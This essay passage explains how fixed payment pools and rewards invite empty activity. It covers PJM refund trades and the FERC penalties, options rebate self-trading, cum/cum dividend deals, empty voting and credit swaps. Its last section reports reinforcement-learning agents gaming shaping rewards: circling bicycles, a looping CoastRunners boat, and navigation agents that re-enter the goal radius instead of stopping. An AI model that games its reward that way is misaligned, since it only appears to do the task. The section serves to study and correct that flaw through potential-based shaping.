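But reservations were public, and other traders noticed that space on the lines was disappearing. Two of them complained to PJM in late July. PJM's independent market monitor called Chen on 2 August, and he agreed to stop. Later that month PJM proposed to stop requiring traders to buy line space for these trades, which would also end the refunds on them. FERC approved the change in September.

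PJM was dividing up a fixed surplus, so Chen's refunds came out of other companies' shares. More than 20 companies lost over $100,000 each, and Appalachian Power lost the most, about $1.45 million. These are the staff's figures, based on information from PJM.

### Can a permitted trade be fraud?

FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2015) set the following amounts, with interest due on the repayments:

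| | Civil penalty | Profit to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Powhatan | $16,800,000 | $3,465,108 |
| CU Fund | $10,080,000 | $1,080,576 |
| HEEP Fund | $1,920,000 | $173,100 |
| Chen | $1,000,000 | – |

The penalties came to $29.8 million, more than six times the profits. Lawyers noticed that FERC had punished people who broke no specific rule of the market, and the title of National Law Review's *FERC Finds Manipulation Violations by Company and Trader that Complied with Tariff* (2015) makes the point. (A tariff, in this sense, is the rulebook that PJM files with FERC.)

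One defence was that the trades carried risk. PJM might have accepted the trade from A to B and rejected the one from B to A, and Chen said he had hoped to "hit a home run" when that happened. He pointed out that he had sometimes offered to pay only $35 when the rules allowed $50, which made a rejection more likely. He also calculated that PJM would have split his pairs this way in 90 to 170 hours during the extreme cold of January 2014.

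FERC didn't believe this, and I think it was right. The cold of 2014 isn't evidence of what Chen hoped for in 2010, and his emails from that year never mention a home run. He testified that he had tried to reduce the chance of a rejection, and Gates had understood that a rejection could be catastrophic. Even $35 was far above the usual price gaps on these routes. Chen's bids exceeded the day-ahead gap in well over 99% of hours between 2008 and 2010.

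The argument about deception is harder to settle. Chen had placed real bids, paid the fees and made no false statement to PJM, which could see every trade. FERC answered that PJM received the two halves of each pair as separate, unlinked bids, so both looked like ordinary bets on congestion. FERC classed the pairs as wash trades, which it had explicitly banned since 2003.

FERC also compared the trades with "Death Star", a scheme the energy company Enron used during California's 2000–2001 power crisis. Enron scheduled power in a circle and collected payments for relieving congestion that it hadn't relieved. California's grid operator could see only the part of the circle inside its own territory. Chen and Powhatan argued that this made Death Star deceptive in a way that their trades were not, since PJM could see both halves of their trades.

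That is a real difference, but PJM's software didn't look for matching pairs, so seeing both halves was of little use until somebody complained. FERC's case still depends on the idea that anyone who bets on congestion implies that they want exposure to it. PJM had never asked traders to state their purpose. If PJM had required them to declare offsetting positions, Chen would have had to give up the refund or lie, and the question of deception would have been much simpler.

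Powhatan also argued that responding to a payment is ordinary business. Wind farms, for example, sometimes pay buyers to take their electricity because each unit they generate earns a tax credit. FERC replied that the ruling Powhatan cited had changed the payment rules to stop wind farms from overproducing. A simpler distinction is that the wind farm still generates the electricity that earns the credit, whereas Chen's paired trades did nothing to make prices more accurate.

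But PJM's refund returned surplus money and, unlike the tax credit, was never intended to encourage anything. FERC had said that nobody was entitled to a particular share, and Powhatan used this to argue that the trades harmed no one. FERC answered that once it had approved a formula, the other users were entitled to the amounts the formula gave them, and the round trips reduced those amounts.

The last dispute was over whether FERC had given traders fair warning. Powhatan said that FERC had known from the Black Oak case that traders might chase the refund, and had approved it anyway. The staff replied that FERC had criticised the practice twice and had relied on the traders' repeated assurances. Other traders had seen the opportunity and had not taken it. One of them, Robert Steele, told Gates that most considered it "rank manipulation".

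The investors' emails weaken the claim of surprise. In March 2010 Gates suggested asking a law firm, FERC or PJM about the refunds, but nobody did. Later that month he told his brother that if PJM demanded the money back, they could bankrupt their company and not pay. This suggests they expected PJM to object, though not necessarily that they thought the trades were illegal. FERC was also partly responsible, because it approved a payment for volume after four companies had warned it what could happen.

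Nobody paid the penalties within the 60 days allowed by law, so FERC asked a federal court in Virginia to enforce them. The parties then spent years disputing procedure. In *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Powhatan Energy Fund, LLC et al* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia considered how far it had to examine the case afresh. The parties also disputed whether FERC had sued in time, and an appeals court ruled in 2020 that it had. Chen and his companies settled in 2021, Powhatan later filed for bankruptcy, and the fraud question never went to trial.

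In a second case, FERC's staff accused City Power Marketing and its owner, Stephen Tsingas, of using sham up-to-congestion trades to collect more than $2 million of the same refunds. The staff proposed $15 million in penalties and the repayment of $1,278,358, according to National Law Review's *FERC Issues Order to Show Cause*. Tsingas was also accused of lying under oath to hide instant messages about the trades, according to FERC's *Show Cause Orders*. In August 2016 a federal court in Washington refused to dismiss the case, accepting that such trades could be fraud if FERC proved its allegations. City Power settled the next year.

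### Why a shared pool attracts empty trades

Simple arithmetic predicts what happened at PJM. Let P be a fixed pool of money, V the total volume that shares it, and c the cost of one unit of volume. Each unit receives P/V. Call a unit empty if its owner wants only the payment. Adding an empty unit is profitable as long as P/V is greater than c, but every addition increases V and so lowers the payment. Traders stop adding units when

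P/V = c

Suppose the pool is $1 million, honest users supply 1 million units, and each unit costs 50 cents in fees. Without empty units, the pool pays $1 per unit. Traders then add empty units until the total reaches 2 million and the payment falls to 50 cents per unit. They collect $500,000 for their 1 million empty units, half the pool, and spend all of it on fees.

Enlarging the pool doesn't help the honest users. If H is their volume, they receive H × P/V, which equals cH once empty trades have driven the payment down to c. The size of the pool has dropped out. With a $2 million pool, traders add 3 million empty units instead of 1 million, and the honest users still get $500,000. In this example, empty trades become unprofitable only when a unit costs $1 or more, the amount that each honest unit would receive if nobody else joined. (Setting the payment below the cost of a round trip is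 one of the remedies discussed later.)

The calculation assumes that many traders can join. A trader with no rivals stops sooner, because each new unit also reduces the payment on the units that trader already has. The most profitable total volume is then

V = √(PH/c)

or about 1.41 million units in the example. The lone trader adds some 414,000 empty units, collects about $293,000, spends about $207,000 and keeps $86,000. That profit attracts imitators, who push the total towards 2 million.

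PJM's surplus changed from hour to hour, but the pattern is similar. If the repayments FERC ordered are a fair measure of profit, Chen and Powhatan kept about 46% of the refunds and spent the rest. Competition had not yet eliminated the gain. Because reservations were public, a few other traders had worked out the method and copied it by the time PJM stepped in.

### Rebates at a fixed rate

Stock and options exchanges often pay for trades at a fixed rate rather than from a shared pool. An order that waits on the exchange until somebody accepts it earns a rebate, while an order that accepts a waiting one pays a fee. Exchanges do this to encourage people to post offers that others can trade against. Because the rate is fixed, extra trades don't dilute the payment, and if the rebate exceeds the total cost, a trader can keep collecting it until someone intervenes.

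Trading with oneself is normally unprofitable because the fee on one side uses up the rebate on the other. According to the SEC (2021), Suyun Gu avoided this in early 2021 by placing orders through brokers that passed rebates on to customers, then filling those orders through brokers that didn't charge customers the fee. Fortune (2021) reported that the idea came from a remark by Vlad Tenev, the chief executive of the trading app Robinhood, at a congressional hearing that February.

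To be fairly sure of trading with themselves, Gu and a friend, Yong Lee, chose options that would pay out only if the price of a "meme stock", a share popular on social media, fell a long way. They reasoned that few people would want these options while the shares were rising, so strangers were less likely to take one of their orders before the two matched. The SEC alleged that Gu made about 11,400 such trades and netted at least $668,671, or about $59 a trade, and that Lee made about 2,300 and netted $51,334. Fortune put the rebates at more than $1 million, perhaps because the SEC's amounts are net.

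According to the SEC, the trades also misled other traders by inflating the volume in rarely traded options, and some placed orders because the market looked busy. Several brokers closed the pair's accounts in March. Gu allegedly carried on until mid-April by lying to brokers about the strategy, using accounts in other people's names, and using virtual private networks to avoid detection. Lee settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed to repay the $51,334 with interest and pay a $25,000 penalty.

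If the allegations are true, Gu's lies to brokers make the deception easier to establish than it was in Chen's case. A 2006 SEC decision didn't depend on such lies. A market-data firm was paying for high trading volume through the Nasdaq exchange, and a trader named Amanat used a computer program to buy and sell the same securities thousands of times within a few days. The SEC held that this was fraud because placing a trade implies that the trade is genuine, and an appeals court upheld the decision. FERC's staff relied on that decision in their case against Chen, whose lawyers replied that Amanat's trades had been more deceptive and had less to do with the payment they earned.

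### Hedged positions held for points

Some crypto exchanges and prediction markets reward activity with points, which users hope to exchange later for a digital token or cash. A user who wants the points but not the risk can take both sides of the same bet.

On one crypto exchange, the user might buy $10,000 of a contract that follows the price of bitcoin, and on another sell $10,000 of the same contract. If bitcoin rises by 10%, the user gains $1,000 on one exchange and loses $1,000 on the other. Both trades can earn points if both exchanges offer them. The hedge is even simpler on a prediction market, where the user can buy both outcomes of an event. If a "yes" share costs 60 cents and a "no" share costs 40 cents, the pair costs $1 and pays $1 however the event turns out. The user pays only trading fees and loses the use of the money in the meantime.

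When the operator plans to divide a fixed number of tokens among all the points, the arithmetic of the shared pool applies, except that nobody knows P in advance. The opposite trades remove users' exposure to bitcoin or the event, but users take on the risk that the token will be worth less than they expected. They add empty volume until the payment they expect no longer covers the cost, so if the token is worth half of what they expected, they will have spent more on fees than they receive.

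Splitting the hedge between two exchanges also risks leaving the user with only one side of it, as when half of one of Chen's pairs was rejected. Each exchange requires a deposit against losses and can't count the user's gains elsewhere. If the price of bitcoin jumps, the exchange where the user has sold may close that position before the user can transfer money to it. That would leave the user with an unhedged $10,000 bet on bitcoin.

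## Tax credits and control rights held without the risk

Users who hedge to earn points collect a reward for holding a position whose risk they have cancelled. The same can happen with much older rights attached to shares and loans. A share can give its owner a tax credit and a vote, and a loan gives the lender a say in what happens when the borrower runs into trouble. These rights usually belong to the legal owner, who can therefore keep them after passing the risk to someone else.

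### A dividend trade, step by step

When a German company pays a dividend, 25% of it goes to the tax office first. A German bank can set that money against its own tax bill or claim it back. Foreign shareholders can't, although tax treaties usually cut their final tax to 15%. This tax credit is worth more to a German bank than to a foreign fund, so the two can share the difference.

*Cum/Cum-Steuergestaltungen* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), gives an example. A foreign fund owns a share worth €100 that is about to pay a dividend of €10. If the fund keeps the share, it receives €7.50 and the tax office keeps €2.50. Instead, the fund sells the share to a German bank for €100 just before the dividend date and agrees to buy it back afterwards for €91, so it ends up with its share and €9.

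The bank has received a dividend of €10 and lost €9 on the share. It owes about 30% tax on the remaining €1, or €0.30, and it can claim the €2.50 that the tax office withheld. Its cash flows are

7.50 − 9.00 − 0.30 + 2.50 = 0.70

The fund is €1.50 better off than if it had kept the share, and the bank has made €0.70. Their joint gain of €2.20 comes entirely from the tax office, which collects €0.30 instead of €2.50. If a treaty already limited the fund's tax to 15%, the joint gain would be €1.20.

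The agreed buy-back price removes the bank's risk. If the bank prefers not to fix a price with the fund, it can remove the risk by selling a future instead. Suppose it sells a future at €91 and the share is worth P after the dividend. The bank makes P − 100 on the share and 91 − P on the future, for a total loss of €9 whatever P is. An equity swap, which executives have used to shed the risk of their own shares, also works. In probably the most common version, the bank borrows the share over the dividend date and pays the fund €9 for the loan.

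Germans call these trades cum/cum because the bank buys the share and takes delivery of it with ("cum") the right to the dividend. In the better-known cum/ex trades, people claimed two refunds for tax that had been withheld once. In a cum/cum trade, the tax office refunds tax that was actually withheld, and does so only once, but the refund goes to a bank that carried none of the share's risk. According to Spengel (2025), a tax economist at the University of Mannheim, the only purpose of the known cum/cum trades was to save this tax.

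### Making the credit depend on risk

German tax officials first had to fight these trades with general rules against abuse. In 2015 the country's highest tax court held that a borrower of shares might own only an empty shell, with the real ownership staying with the lender. That required a close look at each deal. Section 36a of the income tax act, in force since the start of 2016, instead sets conditions that every claimant has to meet:

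- The claimant must own the share without a break for at least 45 days, within a window that runs from 45 days before the dividend falls due to 45 days after.
- Throughout those days, the claimant must bear at least 70% of the risk that the share loses value.
- The claimant must not have to pass on all or most of the dividend to somebody else.

A first draft of the rule was much less strict. It required investors to bear only 30% of the risk, and in *Verschärfung der Steueranrechnung bei deutschen Aktien* (2015), the law firm Dechert interpreted it as allowing the 45 days to be split up.

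A claimant who fails loses three-fifths of the credit. In the example, that is €1.50, the same 15% that a foreign owner would normally have paid under a treaty, so that owner has little or nothing to gain. A fund that would otherwise lose the full 25% still has an incentive, since €0.70 of the €2.20 remains. The statute exempts taxpayers with no more than €20,000 of such dividends a year and those who have held the shares for at least a year.

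Australia introduced a holding rule earlier, in 1997, because "franking credits" were reaching people who did not bear the risks of ownership, as ASX's *Holding period and related payment rules* (2010) explains. Australian companies attach these credits to dividends for the tax they have already paid on their profits. To claim the credits, an investor now has to hold the shares "at risk" for at least 45 days, or 90 for some preference shares, according to ATO's *Franking tax offsets*. The days of purchase and sale don't count, and investors with no more than $5,000 of credits a year are normally exempt, according to ATO's *Holding period rule*.

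A day counts as at risk if the investor keeps at least 30% of the share's possible gains and losses, so an investor can hedge up to about 70%, according to Intelligent Investor. Delta measures this exposure as the change in a position's value when the share price rises by $1. A share has a delta of 1, and a future sold on it about −1. A put option, which gives the right to sell at a fixed price, might have a delta of −0.5. Someone who owns the share and the put has a net delta of 0.5 and so keeps half the risk.

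The law firm HWL Ebsworth gives a simple example in *Your franking credits are at risk*. An investor owns shares for 410 days, but for 400 of those days she also holds a put option that removes too much of the risk. That leaves her only 10 days at risk, so she loses the franking credits.

Delta is harder to apply when the hedge doesn't match the holding. In 2020 the tax office warned investors about arrangements that offset shares with derivatives, and one of its examples used futures on a share index. The Tax Institute (2021), a professional body for tax advisers, wanted that example removed or clarified because it didn't explain how closely the shares had to track the index. If a fund owns shares in forty of an index's two hundred companies and sells futures on the index, the amount of risk it has hedged depends on how closely those forty shares move with the rest.

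In the United States, a company that wants to deduct part of a dividend from its taxable income must generally have held the share for more than 45 days in a 91-day window, under section 246(c) of the Internal Revenue Code. To claim a credit for foreign tax on a dividend, section 901(k) requires at least 16 days in a 31-day window. Neither section sets a percentage of the risk that the owner must keep. A day does not count if the owner has an option or an obligation to sell, has sold the same stock short, or has reduced the risk of loss through a position in similar property.

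Congress added the foreign-tax rule in 1997. In 1992, the computer maker Compaq bought ten million certificates for Royal Dutch shares and sold them just over an hour later. It collected a dividend and claimed a foreign tax credit of about $3.4 million. The tax authority refused the credit, but an appeals court allowed it in 2001, holding that the trade had economic substance and a business purpose. The 1997 rule would have denied the credit regardless of purpose, because Compaq held the certificates so briefly.

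The table shows how each country would treat an investor who holds a hedge for the whole period. It assumes that Germany also measures a put option by its delta.

| Hedge | Risk kept | Germany | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put with delta −0.25 | 75% | Passes | Passes | Clock stops |
| Put with delta −0.5 | 50% | Fails | Passes | Clock stops |
| Future sold on the same share | 0% | Fails | Fails | Clock stops |

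An obvious way to avoid all these tests is to put the hedge in another company in the same group. The German statute blocks this directly by counting price hedges that people or companies close to the taxpayer have taken out. US Treasury regulations count a related party's position only if that party holds it with a view to avoiding the rule, so the tax authority has to prove a motive. Australia covers related parties partly through a second test, the related payments rule, which applies to an investor whose associate passes the benefit of the dividend to somebody else. A separate provision can deny franking credits to anyone who joins a scheme to obtain them.

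None of the three can easily catch a hedge with an unrelated partner that the taxpayer doesn't report. In Germany, the claimant has to prove that the conditions were met. This helps the tax office, but it creates a lot of paperwork for investors who never meant to avoid tax. The legal commentator Dietmar Gosch called section 36a a monster because it needs 32 pages of official instructions.

### Whether the German trades stopped

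Transfers of high-dividend shares around the dividend date fell by 75% after the German rule came in. This figure comes from the finance ministry's interim report, *Evaluation des Gesetzes zur Reform der Investmentbesteuerung* (2023), which compares 2013–2015 with 2016–2018. Transfers of shares that paid no taxable dividend, and so were useless for these trades, stayed fairly stable at a much lower level.

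That comparison is the best evidence that the rule worked, because a general slump in trading should have affected both groups. But separate figures from the financial regulator BaFin show that trading in large German companies around dividend dates had been falling since 2010. The drop in 2016 was especially steep, but some of the decline would probably have happened without the rule. The ministry itself describes the timing as a coincidence of events and a sign that the rule works, and the data support little more than that.

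The report also includes answers from tax officials and the finance industry. The German states that gave a score rated the rule at about 9.2 out of 10 on average, and three industry associations gave it about 9.7. Neither group knew of any cum/cum trades after 2016. These answers are weaker evidence, since the industry has no reason to volunteer bad news and tax audits often finish years later. By October 2025 officials had had more time to look, and Germany's federal government told parliament that intensive checks had still found no later trades that called for new measures (Bundesregierung, 2025).

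Anzinger, Haslehner and Tappen (2022) also found the rule largely effective in *Auswirkungen der Investmentsteuerreform betreffend Vereinbarkeit mit EU-Recht, Verhinderung von Steuersparmodellen und Steuervereinfachung*, a study for the ministry. Spengel disagreed in written evidence to parliament, saying that the tighter conditions had changed nothing and that the trades were still on the market. The finance ministry's scientific advisers take a position between the two. They think people can still get around section 36a because foreign owners pay tax on dividends but not on lending fees or gains from a sale.

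The advisers would tax those payments too, much as the United States has done since 2010 with payments to foreigners that stand in for a dividend. The ministry replies that most of Germany's treaties forbid it to tax foreigners' gains from sales, and that it could hardly collect the money abroad. The German bank, by contrast, files a German tax return and faces regular audits. The ministry has the better argument on enforcement, although the advisers are right that its rule leaves the reason for the trades in place. The ministry is still closing gaps. PwC's *BMF veröffentlicht Referentenentwurf für ein Jahressteuergesetz 2026* reports that a 2026 draft law would make foreign owners of centrally deposited shares apply for a refund instead of getting an exemption in advance.

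Nobody knows how much the earlier trades cost. Spengel's 2021 estimate for 2000 to 2020 starts with the €570 billion in dividends paid by Germany's 30 largest listed companies. About two-thirds went to foreign owners. If half of that passed through cum/cum trades and escaped a 15% tax, the loss was €28.5 billion. The one-half share is an assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

The government objects that a foreigner who simply sells before the dividend date has not improperly avoided tax. A sale becomes part of a cum/cum trade when a side deal leaves the seller with the risk and a cut of the dividend, and investigators can find those deals only case by case. By the end of 2024 tax offices were working on 253 suspected cases, involving about €7.3 billion in credits and refunds.

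### Voting on hedged shares

Shareholders have votes because they bear the consequences of the company's decisions. The owner of 10% of a company loses $50 million if the company overpays by $500 million for a rival, so they have a good reason to vote against the deal. An owner who has hedged those shares loses nothing but keeps the votes. Henry Hu and Bernard Black, two American law professors, called this "empty voting" in *The New Vote Buying* (2006).

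Their best-known example is from 2004, when the drug company Mylan agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals for about $4 billion in Mylan shares. Mylan's share price fell on the news, and its shareholders looked likely to reject the deal. The hedge fund Perry Capital owned about seven million King shares and stood to gain some $28 million if the deal went through. Perry bought 9.9% of Mylan, becoming its largest shareholder, and hedged the position with banks.

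Perry now had almost no exposure to Mylan and a large exposure to King. If Mylan overpaid, Perry's Mylan holding would lose nothing and its King shares would gain. Perry therefore had a reason to vote its Mylan shares for a deal that was bad for Mylan, whereas a voter with no stake might have been indifferent. The companies called off the merger in early 2005 after King had accounting problems, so Perry never voted on it. In 2009 Perry paid $150,000 to settle the SEC's charge that it had disclosed its Mylan stake too late. The SEC did not accuse it of wrongdoing for hedging.

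An investor can also borrow shares just before the record date, the day on which someone must hold shares to be allowed to vote. In 2002 the fund manager Laxey Partners owned about 1% of the property company British Land and borrowed roughly another 8% to support a plan to break up the company.

A dispute at the Canadian telephone company Telus is better documented. In 2012 Telus wanted to convert its non-voting shares into voting shares, one for one. The fund Mason Capital held almost 19% of the voting shares but had sold enough Telus shares short to reduce its net interest in the company to about 0.2%. Mason was betting that voting shares would rise relative to non-voting ones, so it opposed the conversion. Telus eventually converted the shares, but a court held that Mason's hedging alone was not a reason to stop it from calling a shareholder meeting.

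These examples are cited often because few others are as clear. Hu and Black later listed dozens of known or rumoured cases, but many involve investors who hid a stake, which is a different problem. Shareholders rarely have to disclose their hedges, so the shortage of proven cases could mean either that empty voting is rare or that outsiders seldom see it.

Vote borrowing might improve decisions if the borrower wants the company to do well. *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues, 2007) found that investors borrow more shares on record dates and usually pay nothing extra for the vote. It suggests that shareholders with little information may be happy to let better-informed ones vote. That argument doesn't apply to a voter in Perry's position, who may be very well informed about a deal but gain from the wrong result.

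### Lenders who have insured the loan

A lender can buy a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the borrower defaults. The lender still has the right to grant the borrower more time, accept a smaller repayment or force a bankruptcy. Hu and Black call a lender who has these rights but little or none of the risk an "empty creditor".

*Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2011) shows that insurance of this kind can both help and harm. Suppose a lender is owed $100 and would recover $40 in a bankruptcy. The borrower has $70 but would rather not hand it over. An uninsured lender will accept anything above $40, so the borrower can offer $41 and keep the rest. If the lender also holds a swap that pays $30 in a bankruptcy but nothing after a voluntary deal, bankruptcy is worth $70 to the lender, and the borrower has to offer all $70 to avoid it.

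Borrowers who know this have less reason to claim they can't pay, and lenders will lend more. But if the borrower has only $60, the insured lender turns down the $60 and takes the $70. Bankruptcy then produces $40 instead of $60, and the swap seller's payment protects the lender from that loss. In Bolton and Oehmke's model, lenders buy more insurance than is efficient, even when sellers foresee what will happen and charge a fair price. Each lender chooses the amount that gets the most out of borrowers who can pay, and ignores part of the damage when one can't.

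The evidence on whether swaps push companies into bankruptcy is mixed. Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang (2014) found in *Does the Tail Wag the Dog?* that companies became more likely to go bankrupt after trading began in swaps on their debt. Traders may want swaps most on companies heading for trouble, though the study tries to correct for this. Bedendo, Cathcart and El-Jahel (2016) looked at companies already in distress, which is closer to the decision in the model, and found no sign that swaps pushed them into bankruptcy instead of a private deal.

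Few individual cases have been proven here either. In 2019 a New York judge ruled that the telecoms company Windstream had broken the terms of its bonds several years earlier, as the hedge fund Aurelius had claimed. Windstream filed for bankruptcy within days. Many in the market believed that Aurelius owned swaps that would pay more than it could lose on the bonds, but Aurelius never had to reveal its position, and the court had to decide only whether Windstream had broken the terms.

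### Loans that the issuer must not hedge

Before the financial crisis, many lenders bundled mortgages into securities and sold them, earning fees on each loan while investors took the losses. Congress responded with section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which generally requires the sponsor, the firm that organises such a sale, to keep at least 5% of the credit risk and bars the sponsor and its affiliates from hedging it. The European Union also requires 5% and bans hedging.

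The American ban covers hedges tied to the particular loans. Sponsors may still hedge against interest rates and currencies, and they may use a broad credit index if their own securities make up only a small part of it. This resembles the distinction between an executive who hedges the oil price and one who hedges the company's own shares. But if many mortgages fail together, as they did in 2008, an index hedge can cover a good part of the loss on the retained share.

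The ban is also temporary, and for most loans it ends once two years have passed and the pool has shrunk to a third of its original size. Mortgages that meet certain standards are exempt from the start. In 2018 a court also exempted the managers of many funds that buy corporate loans, because these managers never own the loans they would have to retain.

Even a sponsor that obeys the rule may have too little at stake. Suppose a sponsor sells $100 million of loans, and careless checks save it $300,000 but add $2 million to the losses. If it has kept 5% of every class of security, it bears $100,000 of those losses and comes out $200,000 ahead. If its 5% is instead the slice that absorbs losses first, it bears the whole $2 million, unless earlier losses have used up the slice. American sponsors may choose either form.

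## Learning systems that circle to collect progress rewards

A learning system can keep collecting a bonus by never finishing its task. Unlike a firm that wants to hedge the loans it has kept, it doesn't need to find someone to take the risk. The problem can arise with shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress. If the system can make the same progress twice, it gets the reward twice, so going in circles may earn more than finishing.

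### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a system to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that this behaviour was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

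On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, a rider gets about 60 metres nearer to a distant goal and then 60 metres farther away. The rider earned a reward for getting nearer but no penalty for moving away, so it earned the reward again on every lap. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a version in which the bonus is for balancing, and the rider circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That could happen too, but Randløv and Alstrøm attributed the circling to the reward for moving towards the goal.

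A soccer-playing robot from the same period earned a bonus for touching the ball. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reports that the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, and in Parr's account it never tried to score.

The best-known case is a racing boat in the video game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that found an isolated lagoon, where it circled and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the system scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

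*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a badly designed shaping reward. That fits what the designers wanted, but a shaping reward is supposed to come on top of a reward for the task. OpenAI used the game's own score as the reward and assumed it would reflect finishing the race. If finishing added little or nothing to the score, the boat had no real stake in finishing to give up. The U.S. Mint made a similar assumption when it expected people who bought dollar coins to spend them.

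### An agent that kept leaving its goal

A more recent case includes both the stake and the bonus. In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate simulated buildings. Each agent saw a photograph taken at the goal and had up to 1,000 steps to get within a metre of that spot and stop. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 30° or stop.

The team began with a reward formula that Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman had proposed in 2022. Let d be the distance to the goal and θ the angle between the agent's heading and the goal. With the settings that Yadav and colleagues used, the reward at step t was

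5 × [stopped within 1 m] + 5 × [stopped facing the goal] + [inside the 1 m radius] × (θₜ₋₁ − θₜ) + (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.01

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The first two terms are the stake. The third rewards the agent for turning towards the goal once it is close, the fourth rewards it for getting nearer, and the last is a small penalty for time.

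The distance term causes no trouble, because the agent loses exactly as much by walking away as it gained by approaching. The angle term applies only inside the radius, so an agent could walk in, turn towards the goal for a reward, walk out, turn away from the goal without a penalty, and walk in again. The agents learned to do this and never ended the episode.

Suppose each visit takes 20 steps and lets the agent turn 90°. The turn earns 1.57 (90° in radians), and the steps subtract 0.20. Fifty such visits would earn about 69 before discounting, while stopping in the right place and facing the right way earns 10.

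Yadav and colleagues fixed the formula by setting the angle to 180° (3.14 radians) whenever the agent is outside the radius, and by basing the reward on changes in the angle everywhere. An agent that walks in facing 90° away from the goal now earns 1.57 on entry and another 1.57 for turning to face the goal. If it walks out again, it loses all 3.14.

With Yadav and colleagues' largest network, the repair raised the success rate from 76.5% to 82.0%, and a score that also reflects how direct the route was rose from 44.1 to 58.7. With a smaller network, that score rose from 27.9 to 33.5, but the success rate slipped from 60.6% to 59.9%. The figures for the large network probably understate the damage done by the old formula, because Yadav and colleagues report each agent at its best point in training. The large-network agent started exploiting the old formula after about 300 million training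 steps, and from then on its training reward rose sharply while its success rate collapsed. Its best point presumably came before the collapse. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the flaw because it appears only when training is on a large enough scale.

### Charging for the way back

The repair applies a rule that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had worked out more than twenty years earlier. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which is usually higher the closer the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the extra reward

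F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If the potential is the height of a hill, the agent earns something for climbing and pays for going down. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever numbers the designer chooses for Φ.

A three-state example shows how this differs from an ordinary progress bonus. An agent starts at A, moves to B, and then moves to C. At C it can either finish, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 20, or go back to A. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer sets Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5, Φ(C) = 10 and Φ(finish) = 0. The ordinary bonus adds 5 for each step from A to B or from B to C and subtracts nothing for going back.

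| | No bonus | Progress bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 5 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to C | 0 | 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| C to the finish | 20 | 20 | 20 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 10 |
| **Discounted total if the agent finishes at once** | 16.2 | 25.7 | 16.2 |
| **Discounted total if it circles for ever** | 0 | 35.1 | 0 |

With the progress bonus, a lap is worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. A lap takes three steps, so each lap counts for 0.9³ = 0.729 times as much as the one before. An endless series of laps is therefore worth 9.5 / (1 − 0.729), or about 35.1, which is more than the agent gets for finishing. With the potential-based bonus, a lap is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.81 × 10 = 0.

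The potential-based bonus also subtracts 10 when the agent finishes. The agent therefore gets some of the final reward early, when it helps with learning, but the total for finishing is the same 16.2 as with no bonus.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The proof needs only addition. Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

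The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything in the middle cancels. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent goes on forever and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to the value of every policy and can't change which one is best. Klassen points out that it preserves the whole ranking, so a policy that is nearly the best with the bonus is nearly the best without it. Porteus proved a similar result in 1975, according to *Reward Shaping* (2025).

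A loop can earn a positive reward, although descriptions of the theorem often say otherwise. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) states that no cycle brings a net benefit, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns against reading this too literally. A loop of L steps that starts and ends at s is worth (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if the potential is negative. With γ = 0.9, a three-step loop from a state with a potential of −10 earns 2.71. An agent that goes straight from that state to a finish with a potential of zero earns 10 in extra rewards. An agent that makes the loop first earns 2.71 from the loop and 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 afterwards, for the same total of 10.

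The discount factor in the formula also matters, although designers sometimes leave it out, as Parr notes and as Yadav and colleagues did. Leaving it out of the three-state example would make the rewards for a lap 5, 5 and −10. These add up to zero, but the loss comes last and is discounted most, so a lap is worth 1.4. With a final reward of 20 the agent would still do better to finish, but with a final reward of 4 it would do better to circle.

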